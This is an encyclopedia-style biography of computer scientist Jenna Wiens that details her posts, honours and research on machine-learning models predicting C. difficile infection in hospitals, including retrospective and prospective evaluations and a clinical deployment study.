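# Jenna Wiens: career and research in machine learning for health care

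## Wiens's posts, lab and honours

Jenna Wiens is a Canadian computer scientist at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor who works on machine learning for health care. Her research group builds computer models that estimate from routine hospital records which patients are likely to come to harm, for example by catching an infection on the ward or deteriorating suddenly, so that clinicians have time to act. In recent years the group has also studied what doctors do with these estimates, including when the estimates are wrong.

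### Basic terms

A machine learning model is a program that learns from past examples to predict an outcome for new cases. Wiens's examples mostly come from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital record of a patient's diagnoses, tests, drugs, vital signs and locations. Throughout her career, Wiens has worked on predicting infection with *Clostridioides difficile* (*C. difficile*, formerly *Clostridium difficile*), a bacterium that causes severe bowel infection. Patients often catch it in hospital after taking antibiotics.

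Predictions of this kind are usually used for risk stratification, which means ranking patients by their estimated chance of a bad outcome so that those at highest risk can get care first. The order matters because no hospital can isolate every patient or review everyone's drugs each day. The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4 to two patients who later fall ill, and scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who stay well. That makes six pairs of one ill and one well patient. The model orders every pair correctly except one (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. The AUROC depends only on the order, so halving every patient's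 estimated risk would not change it.

Researchers can compute an AUROC retrospectively, on records already collected, or prospectively, on new patients as the hospital treats them. Retrospective tests are cheaper, but stored records can contain entries that staff added or corrected later, which a model at the bedside would not have had. Neither kind of test shows by itself that patients fare better, because that requires someone to act on the predictions and measure the results.

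### Career

Wiens earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering from Carleton University in Ottawa in 2008, then a master's degree in 2010 and a PhD in 2014 from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). These dates come from the tenure file in the University of Michigan Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2020). John Guttag, a professor in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, supervised the doctorate on predicting infections that patients acquire in hospital. After a brief postdoctoral post in the same laboratory, Wiens joined Michigan in 2014 as an assistant professor of computer science and engineering.

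On 20 February 2020 the regents, the university's governing board, approved Wiens's tenure and rank of associate professor, effective from 1 January that year. According to the promotion file, Wiens mainly taught EECS 445, an introduction to machine learning and one of the most popular courses in the computer science curriculum, along with a new graduate course called Practical Machine Learning. Wiens had also supervised 24 undergraduates in research and was advising eight PhD students. One outside reviewer put Wiens among "the top five international leaders" in machine learning for health.

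Promotion files are written to recommend the candidate, and Wiens's is generous in places. It credits her with "demonstrated improvements in patient outcomes in multiple areas of care", but none of the five publications it then lists is a trial of care. Four are papers on prediction and modelling methods, and one is an overview of the field.

The regents approved Wiens's promotion to full professor on 21 May 2026, according to The University Record's *Regents approve faculty promotions*. The University of Michigan Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2026) lists that round of promotions under the 2026–2027 year. Wiens's formal title is professor of electrical engineering and computer science, which is the name of the department. Wiens's home page, the University of Michigan's *About Me*, instead gives "Professor of Computer Science and Engineering", after the division within the department.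 Some university pages still show the older rank, including Michigan Engineering's *A new era in AI health research*, an interview from early 2025.

### Leadership posts

Of Wiens's posts, co-director of Precision Health had the widest reach outside Wiens's own group. Michigan set up the initiative in 2017 to build shared infrastructure for research on patient records and genomes. Wiens co-led its workgroup on data analytics and IT, which launched a platform that gave researchers across the university access to health data and the tools to analyse it. Wiens called the aim "data liquidity" in The University Record's announcement of the co-director appointment, which began on 1 September 2019. The other two directors were Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist, and Michael Boehnke, a biostatistician. Wiens did not yet have tenure, and according to the tenure file, a senior professor would normally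 fill such a role.

In March 2025 the university relaunched Precision Health as AI & Digital Health Innovation, with Wiens continuing as a co-director. The new name marked a shift from building infrastructure to doing research with it. According to Michigan Engineering, the center offers a secure computing environment, built to comply with the US health privacy law HIPAA, that holds de-identified information on more than 5 million patients and a large genomics dataset. Wiens contrasts it with similar systems housed in hospitals elsewhere, saying that at Michigan computer scientists and physicians go through the same clear process to get access. The directorship is also shared across fields, with one co-director each from Michigan Medicine (the university's hospital system), the School of Public Health and the College of Engineering.

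Wiens also co-founded e-HAIL, a joint venture of the engineering college and Michigan Medicine that grew out of a surge of interest in medical AI in 2020. It has about 100 researchers, and some 20 of them meet every two weeks to critique one another's research ideas, usually draft grant proposals. A computer scientist may get comments from a cardiologist and an intensive care specialist before sending a proposal to a funder. Wiens is also associate director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, part of the computer science division, and has held that post since at least early 2023.

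Beyond her work at Michigan, Wiens helped establish Machine Learning for Healthcare, an annual conference run by a nonprofit organisation. She served as its program chair and later sat on the nonprofit's board. NeurIPS (2026), one of the leading machine learning conferences, lists Wiens as a program chair for its meeting in Sydney from 6 to 12 December 2026, with satellite events in Atlanta and Paris. Program chairs are volunteers who oversee how the conference reviews and selects papers. NeurIPS says the senior program chair, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, put the team together after discussions with the conference's board. Doshi-Velez and Wiens had published together at NeurIPS in 2022.

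### The MLD3 group

Wiens heads the research group Machine Learning for Data-Driven Decisions (MLD3), which had grown to nearly a dozen PhD students by 2023. Its projects start from a clinical problem. According to the group's *Research* page at the University of Michigan, it works with more than 30 clinicians and other experts to find questions that matter to patients and require advances in machine learning. The group studies the problem and the dataset at length before developing a new algorithm. Wiens told Michigan Engineering in 2025 that this arrangement makes an engineer a co-leader of the team, not "just a programmer supporting someone else's idea."

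Working this closely with clinicians also led the group to see accuracy as insufficient. Wiens previewed a conference talk in *Countdown to Big Data in Precision Health* (Armitage, 2018), saying that "models deployed in a clinical setting must be credible, robust and actionable." A credible model relies on factors that make sense to a clinician. A robust one keeps working when the hospital or the patients change, and an actionable one points to something staff can do. Wiens expected such tools to augment clinicians rather than replace them.

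The group sorts its research into four lines, and they map fairly well onto those demands.

The first is time-series analysis, which uses data from a patient's whole course over hours or days instead of from a single moment. The group estimates that preparing the data makes up more than 90 percent of this work, so in 2020 it released FIDDLE, free software that turns raw hospital records into a form that models can learn from.

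The second is robust machine learning. Its main problem is shortcuts, patterns that predict the outcome in the training data but have no medical connection to it and fail elsewhere. If a hospital keeps its sickest patients in a unit with its own x-ray machine, a model may learn to recognise the machine's traces on the image instead of the disease. Missing tests cause a related problem, which Wiens's group calls disparate censorship. Patients who aren't tested for a disease are often recorded as not having it, so if doctors test one group less than another, a model trained on those records will underestimate that group's risk.

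A third line of research concerns treatment decisions. The group uses offline reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from records of past care which choices tend to lead to better results, without experimenting on anyone. One difficulty is the number of possible treatment combinations. Ten drugs that a doctor can each give or withhold make 1,024 combinations, and few hospitals have enough patients to learn about every one. The group addressed this by breaking combinations into their component treatments. Another of its methods offers a set of nearly equivalent treatments for the clinician to choose from, who may know about a side effect or a patient's preference that isn't in the data.

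The fourth and newest line of research is human-AI collaboration, specifically how clinicians respond to a model's output. Michael Sjoding, a Michigan physician and the group's main clinical collaborator, has contributed much to this work.

Early in her career, Wiens also worked outside medicine, using player-tracking data from the National Basketball Association to recognise how teams defend against ball screens.

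The money has come largely from federal agencies. Wiens's page at the University of Michigan and Michigan Engineering's *Precision health pioneer named to MIT Technology Review innovator list* between them record these main grants:

| Year | Funder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | National Science Foundation (CAREER award) | Making clinical models adaptable, intelligible and actionable |
| 2016 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), $9.2 million | Four years of research on *C. difficile* with Michigan Medicine |
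| 2017 | Michigan Institute for Data Science, $1.25 million | Medical prediction models at a new center, MiCHAMP |
| 2019 | NIH | Learning the best treatment for acute dyspnea (sudden shortness of breath) |
| 2020 | Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Data-driven interventions to reduce *C. difficile* |
| 2021 | NIH | Human-AI collaboration in diagnosing acute dyspnea |

The two large sums went to teams that included Wiens, who was a co-investigator on the $9.2 million grant and one of the investigators at MiCHAMP. According to the tenure file, Wiens's own share of all outside funding was more than $3.8 million by early 2020. The earlier grants were mostly for work on prediction, while those from 2019 onward fund work on what clinicians should do and how they decide.

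Students lead most of the papers. Shengpu Tang was first author of the paper that introduced FIDDLE and of much of the decision-making research, including the 2020 method that offers clinicians several near-equivalent treatments and the 2022 work on combinations. Tang then led the group's 2025 study of AI-guided infection prevention at a hospital, with Erkin Ötleş as a co-author. Ötleş focused more on how models are used in hospitals, and was first author of a 2021 paper on why a model's performance changes between retrospective and prospective evaluation and of a 2023 paper on replacing a model with a better one. Clinicians who have learned when to trust the old model's rankings may do worse for a while after the replacement, and the 2023 paper proposes a way to measure and preserve agreement between the old and new rankings.

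### Honours

*Forbes* put Wiens on its 30 Under 30 list for science and health care in 2015, a year after she finished her doctorate. In 2016 she received the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a grant that funds planned research by faculty near the start of their careers.

In 2017, MIT Technology Review named Wiens one of its Innovators Under 35. Its profile, *Jenna Wiens, 31*, cites a 2015 report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that attributed almost half a million infections in the United States in a single year, and 15,000 deaths directly, to *C. difficile*. The profile credits Wiens with models that search a hospital's health records, including prescriptions, lab results and procedures, for the risk factors particular to that hospital.

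Wiens explained what was new by comparing the approach with older practice, in which researchers start from a few variables they already believe to be risk factors. "Our approach essentially throws everything in that's available," Wiens told the magazine. According to Michigan Engineering, software automatically extracted more than 10,000 variables from the records. Using so many variables lets a model find risks that nobody had thought to list, and makes it easier to rebuild for another hospital with different records. It also lets the model pick up patterns with no medical meaning, a weakness the group later studied in its work on shortcuts.

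The magazine suggested that hospitals could use the models to treat patients earlier or prevent infections outright. Researchers could also use accurate risk scores to recruit the most vulnerable patients for clinical trials of new antibiotics before they became infected. Such trials are hard to organise for *C. difficile* because the infection comes on so fast that there is little time to enrol anyone. Asked whether hospitals would pay for data scientists, Wiens answered that "there is a bigger cost to not using the data", since people were dying of infections they had caught while seeking care.

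That argument holds only if prediction leads to prevention, and the evidence in 2017 did not show that it did. Wiens had developed the model on one year's admissions and tested it retrospectively on the next year's. The citation refers to what hospitals "could learn to prevent". The selection criteria required only work with the potential to transform the world, so a promising method could be honoured.

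In late 2017 Michigan gave Wiens the Morris Wellman professorship, which it reserves for junior faculty with outstanding teaching and research. In 2020 Wiens received a Sloan Research Fellowship in computer science for "harnessing patient data to improve healthcare outcomes", according to University of Michigan ECE's *Jenna Wiens* news page.

In 2023 Wiens received the Sarah Goddard Power Award, which Michigan's Academic Women's Caucus gives for contributions to the betterment of women through leadership, scholarship or other professional work, according to the University of Michigan's *Four to receive Sarah Goddard Power Awards from AWC*. e-HAIL's *Jenna Wiens receives U-M Sarah Goddard Power Award for outstanding research* also lists mentoring women among the criteria. Rada Mihalcea, the Michigan computer scientist who nominated Wiens, praised Wiens for mentoring students from diverse backgrounds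 and building "entire professional communities". The biography in CEW+'s *The 2023 Sarah Goddard Power Award* (2023) notes that women earn fewer than a quarter of bachelor's degrees and PhDs in computer science. It also describes two Michigan programs in which Wiens took part. Explore Graduate Studies, which Wiens helped develop, guides undergraduates through applying for a doctorate, and CS Kickstart is a week-long introduction to computer science for first-year students new to the field.

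Wiens's most recent major prize is the Carl Friedrich von Siemens Research Award from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, received in January 2024. The foundation chooses the winners from candidates for its regular research award who will work with a host in or near Munich. The award came with 65,000 euros and a research stay. Wiens spent the stay in Karsten Borgwardt's machine learning department at Martinsried, according to the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry's *Carl Friedrich von Siemens Research Award winner joins Max Planck Institute*. In a statement published by the Humboldt Foundation, the nominator credits Wiens with identifying "key characteristics for the safe and meaningful adoption of machine learning in healthcare". This praise was for knowing what a hospital should require of a model before relying on it, whereas the 2017 citation focused on what a model could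 find in the data.

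## Doctoral research at MIT on predicting hospital infections

Wiens's first research at MIT was on heartbeats. Cardiologists read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to find ectopic beats, which start outside the heart's normal pacemaker. Doctors can recognise these beats in different patients, but programs had much more trouble, because the same kind of beat looks different from one person to the next. A program trained for one patient does better, but an expert must first label many of that patient's beats. Wiens's 2010 master's thesis, *Machine learning for patient-adaptive ectopic beat classification*, written under John Guttag, addressed this problem.

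Their solution was active learning, in which the program chooses the examples that the expert should label. In *Active Learning Applied to Patient-Adaptive Heartbeat Classification*, Wiens and Guttag reported that their method needed over 90% less data from each patient than the methods they compared it with. In *Patient-Adaptive Ectopic Beat Classification using Active Learning*, Wiens and Guttag (2010) ran a related test on 48 half-hour recordings, using fewer than 37 labelled beats per patient on average, or about 30 seconds of data. The program detected 96.2% of the ectopic beats that arise in the heart's lower chambers and correctly left 99.9% of the other beats unflagged.

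The infection research started from a similar problem. A model that works for hospitals in general may work badly for a particular one, and a single hospital rarely has enough labelled cases to train a good model from scratch. Wiens also worked on basketball analytics during these years.

### The problem of the thesis

In *Learning to prevent healthcare-associated infections*, Wiens (2014) reports that on any given day, about 4% of inpatients in US acute care hospitals have an infection linked to their care. Only about 1% of inpatients get *C. difficile*, so taking preventive measures for everyone would mostly be wasted effort. Wiens hypothesized that infections persisted partly because hospitals could not accurately tell who was at risk.

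In her thesis, Wiens named five obstacles to building a model that predicts infections. Many factors affect a patient's risk, and the risk changes during the stay as the patient gets new drugs or moves to another room. Infections are rare, so even a large hospital has few cases to learn from. Hospitals differ in their patients and their records. Finally, the labels are uncertain, since a positive test doesn't show when the patient's risk first rose, and hospitals usually don't test patients without symptoms. Wiens worked on these problems with Guttag and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, who co-authored all the main infection papers.

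### Thousands of variables

Earlier risk scores for *C. difficile* used at most a dozen variables, often so that staff could add up the score by hand. In *Learning Data-Driven Patient Risk Stratification Models for Clostridium difficile*, Wiens, Campbell and colleagues (2014) tested what a hospital would gain by using all the data in its records instead.

Wiens and colleagues used Washington Hospital Center's records from April 2011 to April 2013. They kept adults who stayed at least 24 hours and had not tested positive by then, which left 69,568 admissions. The model predicted once for each admission, at 24 hours, whether the patient would test positive before leaving. The team trained it on the first year's 34,846 admissions, which included 372 cases, and tested it on the second year's 34,722, which included 355. Splitting the data by date imitates real use, because a hospital can only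 train a model on past patients.

Software extracted 10,859 variables for each admission, nearly all yes-or-no facts, such as whether a lab result was high or a doctor had ordered a certain drug. Some described colonization pressure, a measure of how many patients in the same unit or hospital have *C. difficile*. The team dropped variables that applied to fewer than 1% of patients, leaving 1,017. For comparison, they built a second model from 14 known risk factors that physicians had selected, including being 70 or older, a recent hospital stay, dialysis, certain antibiotics and an earlier *C. difficile* infection.

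Both models used L2-regularized logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each variable a weight, adds up the weights of the variables that apply to a patient, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w^{T}x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the patient's list of ones and zeros, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant that sets the baseline risk. Training looks for the values that make the following expression as small as possible:

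$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^{2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (b + w^{T}x_i)}\right)$$

The label $y_i$ is +1 if patient $i$ tested positive and −1 otherwise. The sum on the right measures how badly the model fits the training patients. It grows when the model gives a low probability to someone who tested positive, or a high probability to someone who did not.

The term on the left is the L2 penalty. It discourages large weights by adding up the squares of all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. Without it, a model with 1,017 weights and only 372 cases could easily fit coincidences. If several infected patients happened to have the same doctor, the model might give that doctor a large weight that wouldn't help predict infections the following year.

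Squaring also makes the model share weight between variables that overlap. If two variables always occur together, a weight of 1 on one adds 1 to the sum of squares, while a weight of 0.5 on each has the same effect on the prediction and adds only 0.5. The main alternative, L1 regularization, penalises the absolute size of the weights and may drop one of the two variables. Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2016) avoided L1 in *Patient Risk Stratification with Time-Varying Parameters*, partly because clinicians would be unlikely to trust a model that had dropped a known risk factor.

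On the second year's patients, the 1,017-variable model reached an AUROC of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83), compared with 0.71 (0.69 to 0.75) for the model based on the 14 known risk factors. Adding the rare variables back made almost no difference. The gap was just as wide among patients still in hospital after 48 hours without a positive test (0.79 compared with 0.69).

The team also compared the patients that each model placed in roughly the top 5% for risk. The larger model caught 26 more of the eventual cases and raised fewer false alarms. This 38% gain in sensitivity, the share of cases that a model catches, implies that the larger model caught about 95 of the 355 cases and missed nearly three-quarters of them.

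The model made its prediction so early in the stay that it flagged some patients several days before they tested positive. Others tested positive soon after the prediction, and according to the study, some patients had probably arrived with the infection. Identifying them early could still help a hospital stop the bacterium from spreading, but it could not prevent their own infections.

The team built the 14-variable model as a baseline instead of using a published score. They left out colonization pressure, which some earlier scores had included, because a doctor can't readily calculate it. This omission may explain part of the larger model's advantage, so the study is better evidence that using the whole record helps than that the larger model beats every earlier score.

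### Risk that changes from day to day

A prediction made on the first day of a hospital stay does not account for an antibiotic started on the fifth. Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2012) addressed this problem in *Patient Risk Stratification for Hospital-Associated C. diff as a Time-Series Classification Task* by treating each stay as a sequence of daily risk scores.

Nobody can measure daily risk directly, so it is hard to train a model to predict it. *Learning Evolving Patient Risk Processes for C. Diff Colonization* (2012), a workshop paper by the same three researchers, points out that patients who eventually get infected are not necessarily at higher risk on every day of their stay. The team still labelled every day of those patients' stays positive, hoping to identify high-risk patients as early as possible.

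They expected some of the labels to be wrong, so they used a soft-margin support vector machine, which finds a boundary between positive and negative days but lets some days fall on the wrong side. A day's distance from the boundary became its risk score. They then classified the whole sequence of scores with a second classifier, which used 17 summary figures, including the average, the peak and the share of days on the high-risk side.

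Earlier studies often assessed uninfected patients' risk on the day of discharge, when patients tend to be healthier, so a model could do well by recognising who was about to go home. Wiens and colleagues instead used the midpoint of the stay, or the fifth day if that came later. For infected patients, they used only data from at least two days before the positive test, to reduce the chance that the model would rely on symptoms or treatment of the infection.

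The data covered 9,751 stays of a week or more, and in 177 of them the patient tested positive on day 7 or later. The current day's score alone gave an AUROC of 0.69. Averaging the daily scores raised it to 0.75, and using the 17 summary figures raised it to 0.79. The test set had only 50 infected patients, so the 0.79 estimate has a wide confidence interval (0.73 to 0.85). The 17-figure method was better than the current day's score by a statistically significant margin, but not better than the simple average by such a margin.

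In the 2012 method, a patient's data could change each day but the weights stayed the same. The 2016 paper let the weights change as well. For example, an earlier infection might matter most when a patient arrives, while the ward might matter more the longer the patient stays there. Wiens and colleagues divided the stay into six periods: day 1, day 2, day 3, days 4–5, days 6–9, and day 10 onwards.

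Six separate models would each have had only about a sixth of the training data. The team instead used multitask learning, which trains related models together so that they can share what they have in common. The weights for period $j$ were

$$w_j = w_0 + v_j$$

where $w_0$ applies to the whole stay and $v_j$ is an adjustment for that period. The L2 penalty covers both parts, so an adjustment stays close to zero unless the data from that period support a larger one. To smooth out sudden swings, the final risk score for each day was the average of all the daily estimates up to then.

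The factor with the largest weight changed over time. It was a *C. difficile* infection in the past year through day 5, then pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, and from day 10 a particular medical unit. These weights can suggest what to investigate, but they don't establish causes, because a drug may raise the risk itself or may just be common among sicker patients.

The team tested the method on 24,399 admissions from the following year in which the patient was still in hospital at the end of the third day. Its AUROC was 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84), as the thesis had reported. A single model with fixed weights also reached 0.81, and six separately trained models reached 0.80. The multitask method was slightly better than the fixed weights for patients with longer stays, but the difference was not statistically significant. Letting the weights change was therefore more useful for showing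 how risk factors shift than for improving accuracy.

The warnings often came early enough to be useful. When the team set the model's threshold to flag about a tenth of patients, around half of the correct warnings came at least seven days before the positive test.

### Using data from other hospitals

More than half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, which means fewer than 8,000 admissions a year. If 1% of those patients get an infection, the hospital has fewer than 80 cases a year to learn from. Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2014), in *A study in transfer learning*, tried to make up for the shortage with other hospitals' records. Transfer learning means using data from a related setting to improve predictions in the setting of interest, called the target.

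Hospitals don't all record the same variables, however. The study covered 132,853 admissions at three hospitals in the same network, MedStar Health, yet only 256 of the 578 variables existed at all three. Many of the others referred to local units or individual doctors.

To build a model for a target hospital, the team removed any variables the target did not have from the other hospitals' records. They kept the variables found only at the target and filled them with zeros for patients from elsewhere, so they could train one logistic regression on patients from all the hospitals. The table compares this approach with using only the target's data and using only the other hospitals' data, with all predictions made at admission.

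| Target hospital | Beds | Cases in its training data | AUROC, own data only | AUROC, other hospitals' data only | AUROC, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 180 | 82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | About 250 | 161 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| C | Over 900 | 426 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Data from the other hospitals clearly helped only at the smallest hospital. The largest had enough cases of its own, and a model trained entirely on the other two did much worse there. Variables specific to one hospital also mattered. When Wiens and colleagues removed the 177 found only at hospital C, the AUROC of that hospital's own model fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

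It was also hard to guess which hospital's data would be most useful. Hospitals A and B are ten miles apart and have more variables in common, but data from C, in another city, seemed to work better for A than data from B did. Wiens and her coauthors warned that with more hospitals, adding outside data could even make predictions worse.

### Why most flagged patients stay well

More data can improve a model's ranking of patients by risk, but it doesn't make the infection more common. In a hypothetical hospital with 10,000 patients, 1%, or 100, will get infected. A model with an AUROC of about 0.8 might catch half of them and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. It would then flag 50 patients who will get infected and 990 who won't, so fewer than one in 20 flagged patients would get the infection.

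If 10% of patients got infected instead, the same model would flag 500 correctly and 900 wrongly, so more than a third of its warnings would be right. The AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it does not depend on how common the infection is.

The real figures from the 2016 study were close to those of the illustrative hospital. The model flagged 2,440 patients, of whom 103 tested positive, and it missed another 139 cases. About 4% of its warnings were right, roughly four times the rate among all the patients tested. Whether that is good enough depends on what the hospital does with the warnings. Reviewing the antibiotics of 24 patients to reach one who would get infected may be worthwhile, but giving all 24 a private room may not be.

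In the 2012 study, 26 of 98 warnings were correct, a much higher share, but the researchers had kept only about ten uninfected patients for each infected one. The full data had about 54, so a much smaller share of the warnings would have been right in ordinary use.

### Limits of the retrospective tests

All these tests were retrospective, so they can't show whether a warning would have changed what staff did, or whether that change would have prevented an infection. The 2014 Washington study suggested trials of preventive measures in high-risk patients, which would have addressed the second question.

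The records also didn't always show who got infected. Someone who developed symptoms after going home counted as uninfected unless the hospital readmitted and tested them. A good result on the next year's patients also didn't guarantee good results later. Wiens and colleagues expected their model to get worse unless someone updated it as the hospital's patients, staff and record systems changed.

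The researchers built a version of the model with about 1,000 variables into the Washington hospital's record system, where it calculated a new score for each patient every day and displayed it alongside the patient's other information. In mid-2014 they were still exploring how to make the score part of routine care. The papers don't report what staff did with the score or whether infections fell. The same questions came up again at Michigan after Wiens and new collaborators developed models for two hospitals in 2018.

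## The infection model in use at Michigan, and the question of benefit

### One method, two hospitals

For their next *C. difficile* study, published in 2018, Wiens and colleagues at Michigan, MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH) in Boston used the same method at Michigan and MGH but trained a separate model for each hospital, whereas the earlier transfer-learning work had pooled hospitals' records. Jeeheh Oh, then a graduate student at Michigan, and Maggie Makar of MIT led the study.

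In the University of Michigan's *Preventing deadly hospital infections with machine learning*, Wiens explained that differences between hospitals in layout, testing rules and even how staff use the record system can make a pooled model perform poorly. In an early version of the work, reported in 2017 in *A data-driven approach to predict daily risk of Clostridium difficile infection*, Makar, Oh and colleagues had found, for example, that locations within the hospital were among the top risk factors at one hospital and among the protective factors at the other.

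The 2018 study covered almost 257,000 admissions. *An integrated pipeline for prediction of Clostridioides difficile infection* (Li, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2023) reports that the study's Michigan model, built from 191,014 admissions over six years, had an AUROC of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.84). The MGH model, built from 65,718 admissions over two years, reached 0.75 (0.73 to 0.78). According to the university's announcement, the models could have correctly flagged half of the infected patients at least five days before staff collected the diagnostic sample.

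These were again retrospective results, and the announcement presented the benefits as conditional on prospective studies.

### From stored records to live data

Models often do worse in use than in development. The usual explanation is that patients and medical practice change over time. This is one form of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it later receives. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötleş, Oh and colleagues (2021) tested a second explanation, that the live data feed differs from the stored records.

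Michigan's researchers normally work from a data warehouse, which receives hospital records between a day and a week after staff enter them. That is too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a second feed that supplied data on drugs, vital signs and locations within eight hours. From July 2020 to June 2021 the model used this feed to score every eligible adult inpatient each day, but nobody treating the patients saw the scores.

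The model was a newer version of the multitask logistic regression from the doctoral work. The team trained it on 175,934 hospital stays from 2013 to 2017, of which 1,589 involved an infection, and gave it 8,070 yes-or-no variables. After the live year ended, they extracted the same year's data again from the warehouse. This gave them three sets of results to compare:

| Period | Source of data | Stays | AUROC (95% CI) | Brier score (95% CI) |
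|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019–June 2020 | Warehouse | 25,341 | 0.778 (0.744–0.815) | 0.163 (0.161–0.165) |
| July 2020–June 2021 | Warehouse | 26,864 | 0.783 (0.755–0.815) | 0.186 (0.184–0.188) |
| July 2020–June 2021 | Live feed | 26,864 | 0.767 (0.737–0.801) | 0.189 (0.186–0.191) |

The first two rows differ only in the year, and the last two only in the source of the data. The total gap between the old warehouse result and the live result therefore splits into two parts:

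$$\Delta = \underbrace{(0.778 - 0.783)}_{\text{change of year}} + \underbrace{(0.783 - 0.767)}_{\text{change of data source}} = -0.005 + 0.016 = 0.011$$

On these figures, the model ranked patients slightly better in the new year, despite the pandemic, and the live feed accounted for the whole loss in performance. However, the confidence interval for the total gap runs from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no real loss. Only 188 patients in the live year had an infection, too few to measure differences this small. The study's firmest result is that the model ranked patients about as well with live data as with stored data.

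The Brier score, by contrast, got worse mainly because of the change of year. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an infection, 0 for none), so lower is better. Ötleş and colleagues called the model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted risks match actual ones, "fair", which seems generous. In the first year 0.6% of stays involved an infection, so giving every patient a risk of 0.6% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.006. The model's Brier score of 0.163 implies that patients' peak scores were typically far above their real risk. This does little harm if a hospital only uses the scores to decide whom to flag, but a clinician shouldn't read a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance of infection.

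The team also looked for faults in the live feed. About a fifth of the variables differed between the live feed and the warehouse on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers replaced one group of live variables at a time with the warehouse version, using data from the first half of the year. Replacing patients' past medications raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787, the largest gain of any group. The live system had to combine old and new tables to cover the previous 90 days of medications. It also relied on codes for whether an earlier visit was an inpatient stay, and those codes can change later.

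The live system did not run on 10 of the 356 days, mostly because of a fault in the feed of admissions and transfers. A hospital can repair faults of this kind, unlike changes in its patients. Of the 46 stays in which the live and warehouse scores differed by more than 0.5, 41 included many of the days when the system did not run.

At the threshold the team chose, 2.6% of the live warnings were correct, or about one in 38, compared with 3.6% the year before.

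Live testing then expanded to MGH. Meghana Kamineni was first author of a prospective evaluation at both hospitals, which the University of Michigan research page lists under 2022 and 2023. Testing at a second hospital was useful because problems with a data feed are likely to be local. In *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI*, Tang, Shepard and colleagues (2025) cite this evaluation and the 2021 study as signs of promise, but add that the effect of such models on patients was still unknown. They set out to measure that effect in their own study.

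### Using the model to guide care

Tang and colleagues compared two years at Michigan Medicine. The first ran from September 2021 to August 2022, before staff received any predictions, and the second was calendar year 2023. They left out the four months in between, when the hospital was introducing the system.

Each morning before rounds, the model scored every patient who had been in hospital for more than 24 hours and had not tested positive. The team set a threshold at the 91st percentile of past scores, and patients who passed it counted as high-risk for the rest of their stay. In a simulation on past data, this threshold caught 31% of future cases, and flagged patients got infected at five times the usual rate. It also kept the expected number of alerts to about five a week in each unit.

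A flag triggered a bundle of measures. In ten units with a history of infections, the patient's doctor or other lead practitioner saw two alerts on opening the record. One was a prompt to enter a nursing order for a sign on the patient's door, telling everyone who entered to wash their hands with soap and water, because alcohol gel does not kill *C. difficile* spores. The other suggested ways to make the patient less susceptible, such as stopping unnecessary antibiotics or acid-suppressing drugs, recommending yogurt, or checking whether a reported penicillin-type allergy was real.

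Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw the flag in the dashboard they already used to review medications. On working days, physicians from the study team also reviewed the records of the patients at highest risk and contacted their care teams with specific advice.

The main outcome was the rate of laboratory-confirmed *C. difficile* infection. The table gives this rate and the use of several antibiotics, both adjusted for differences between the two groups of patients. Antibiotic use is measured in days of treatment per 1,000 days that patients were present.

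| Outcome | Before | After | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 5.76 | 5.65 | −0.11 (−1.43 to 1.18) |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 59.21 | 49.58 | −9.64 (−12.93 to −6.28) |
| Ampicillin-sulbactam | 20.45 | 17.63 | −2.82 (−4.59 to −1.03) |
| Clindamycin | 3.38 | 2.34 | −1.04 (−1.60 to −0.47) |
| Carbapenems | 16.05 | 16.90 | 0.85 (−1.43 to 3.13) |
| Fluoroquinolones | 26.44 | 28.32 | 1.88 (−0.90 to 4.43) |
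| Cefepime with metronidazole | 9.00 | 10.98 | 1.98 (0.52 to 3.43) |

Infections barely changed (P = .85). Use of three antibiotics linked to *C. difficile* fell significantly, with piperacillin-tazobactam down by about 16%. Use of cefepime with metronidazole rose, but the rise was not significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. Doctors can use that combination in place of piperacillin-tazobactam, so some of the fall may reflect substitution.

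The study's summary concludes that AI tools "may support CDI prevention and antimicrobial stewardship", where CDI means *C. difficile* infection and stewardship means avoiding unnecessary antibiotics. The results support the claim about stewardship much better than the claim about prevention.

Interviews and observations help explain the split. The team interviewed 17 practitioners. Six said they tended to ignore the alerts, and ten couldn't remember what was in them. Each practitioner received only one or two of these alerts a week, but already had to respond to an estimated six to eight others a day. Handwashing required several new habits. A practitioner had to place the order, a nurse had to put up the sign, and everyone entering had to walk to a sink. Some people failed to do their part at every stage, and observers found that few followed the signs.

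The pharmacists only had to reorder their existing work. All seven who were interviewed had contacted care teams because of the flags, and six said the new routine was not disruptive. Clinicians sometimes had good reasons to refuse the advice. One physician assistant explained that lung transplant patients need acid suppression because reflux raises the risk of rejection.

### What a before-and-after study can establish

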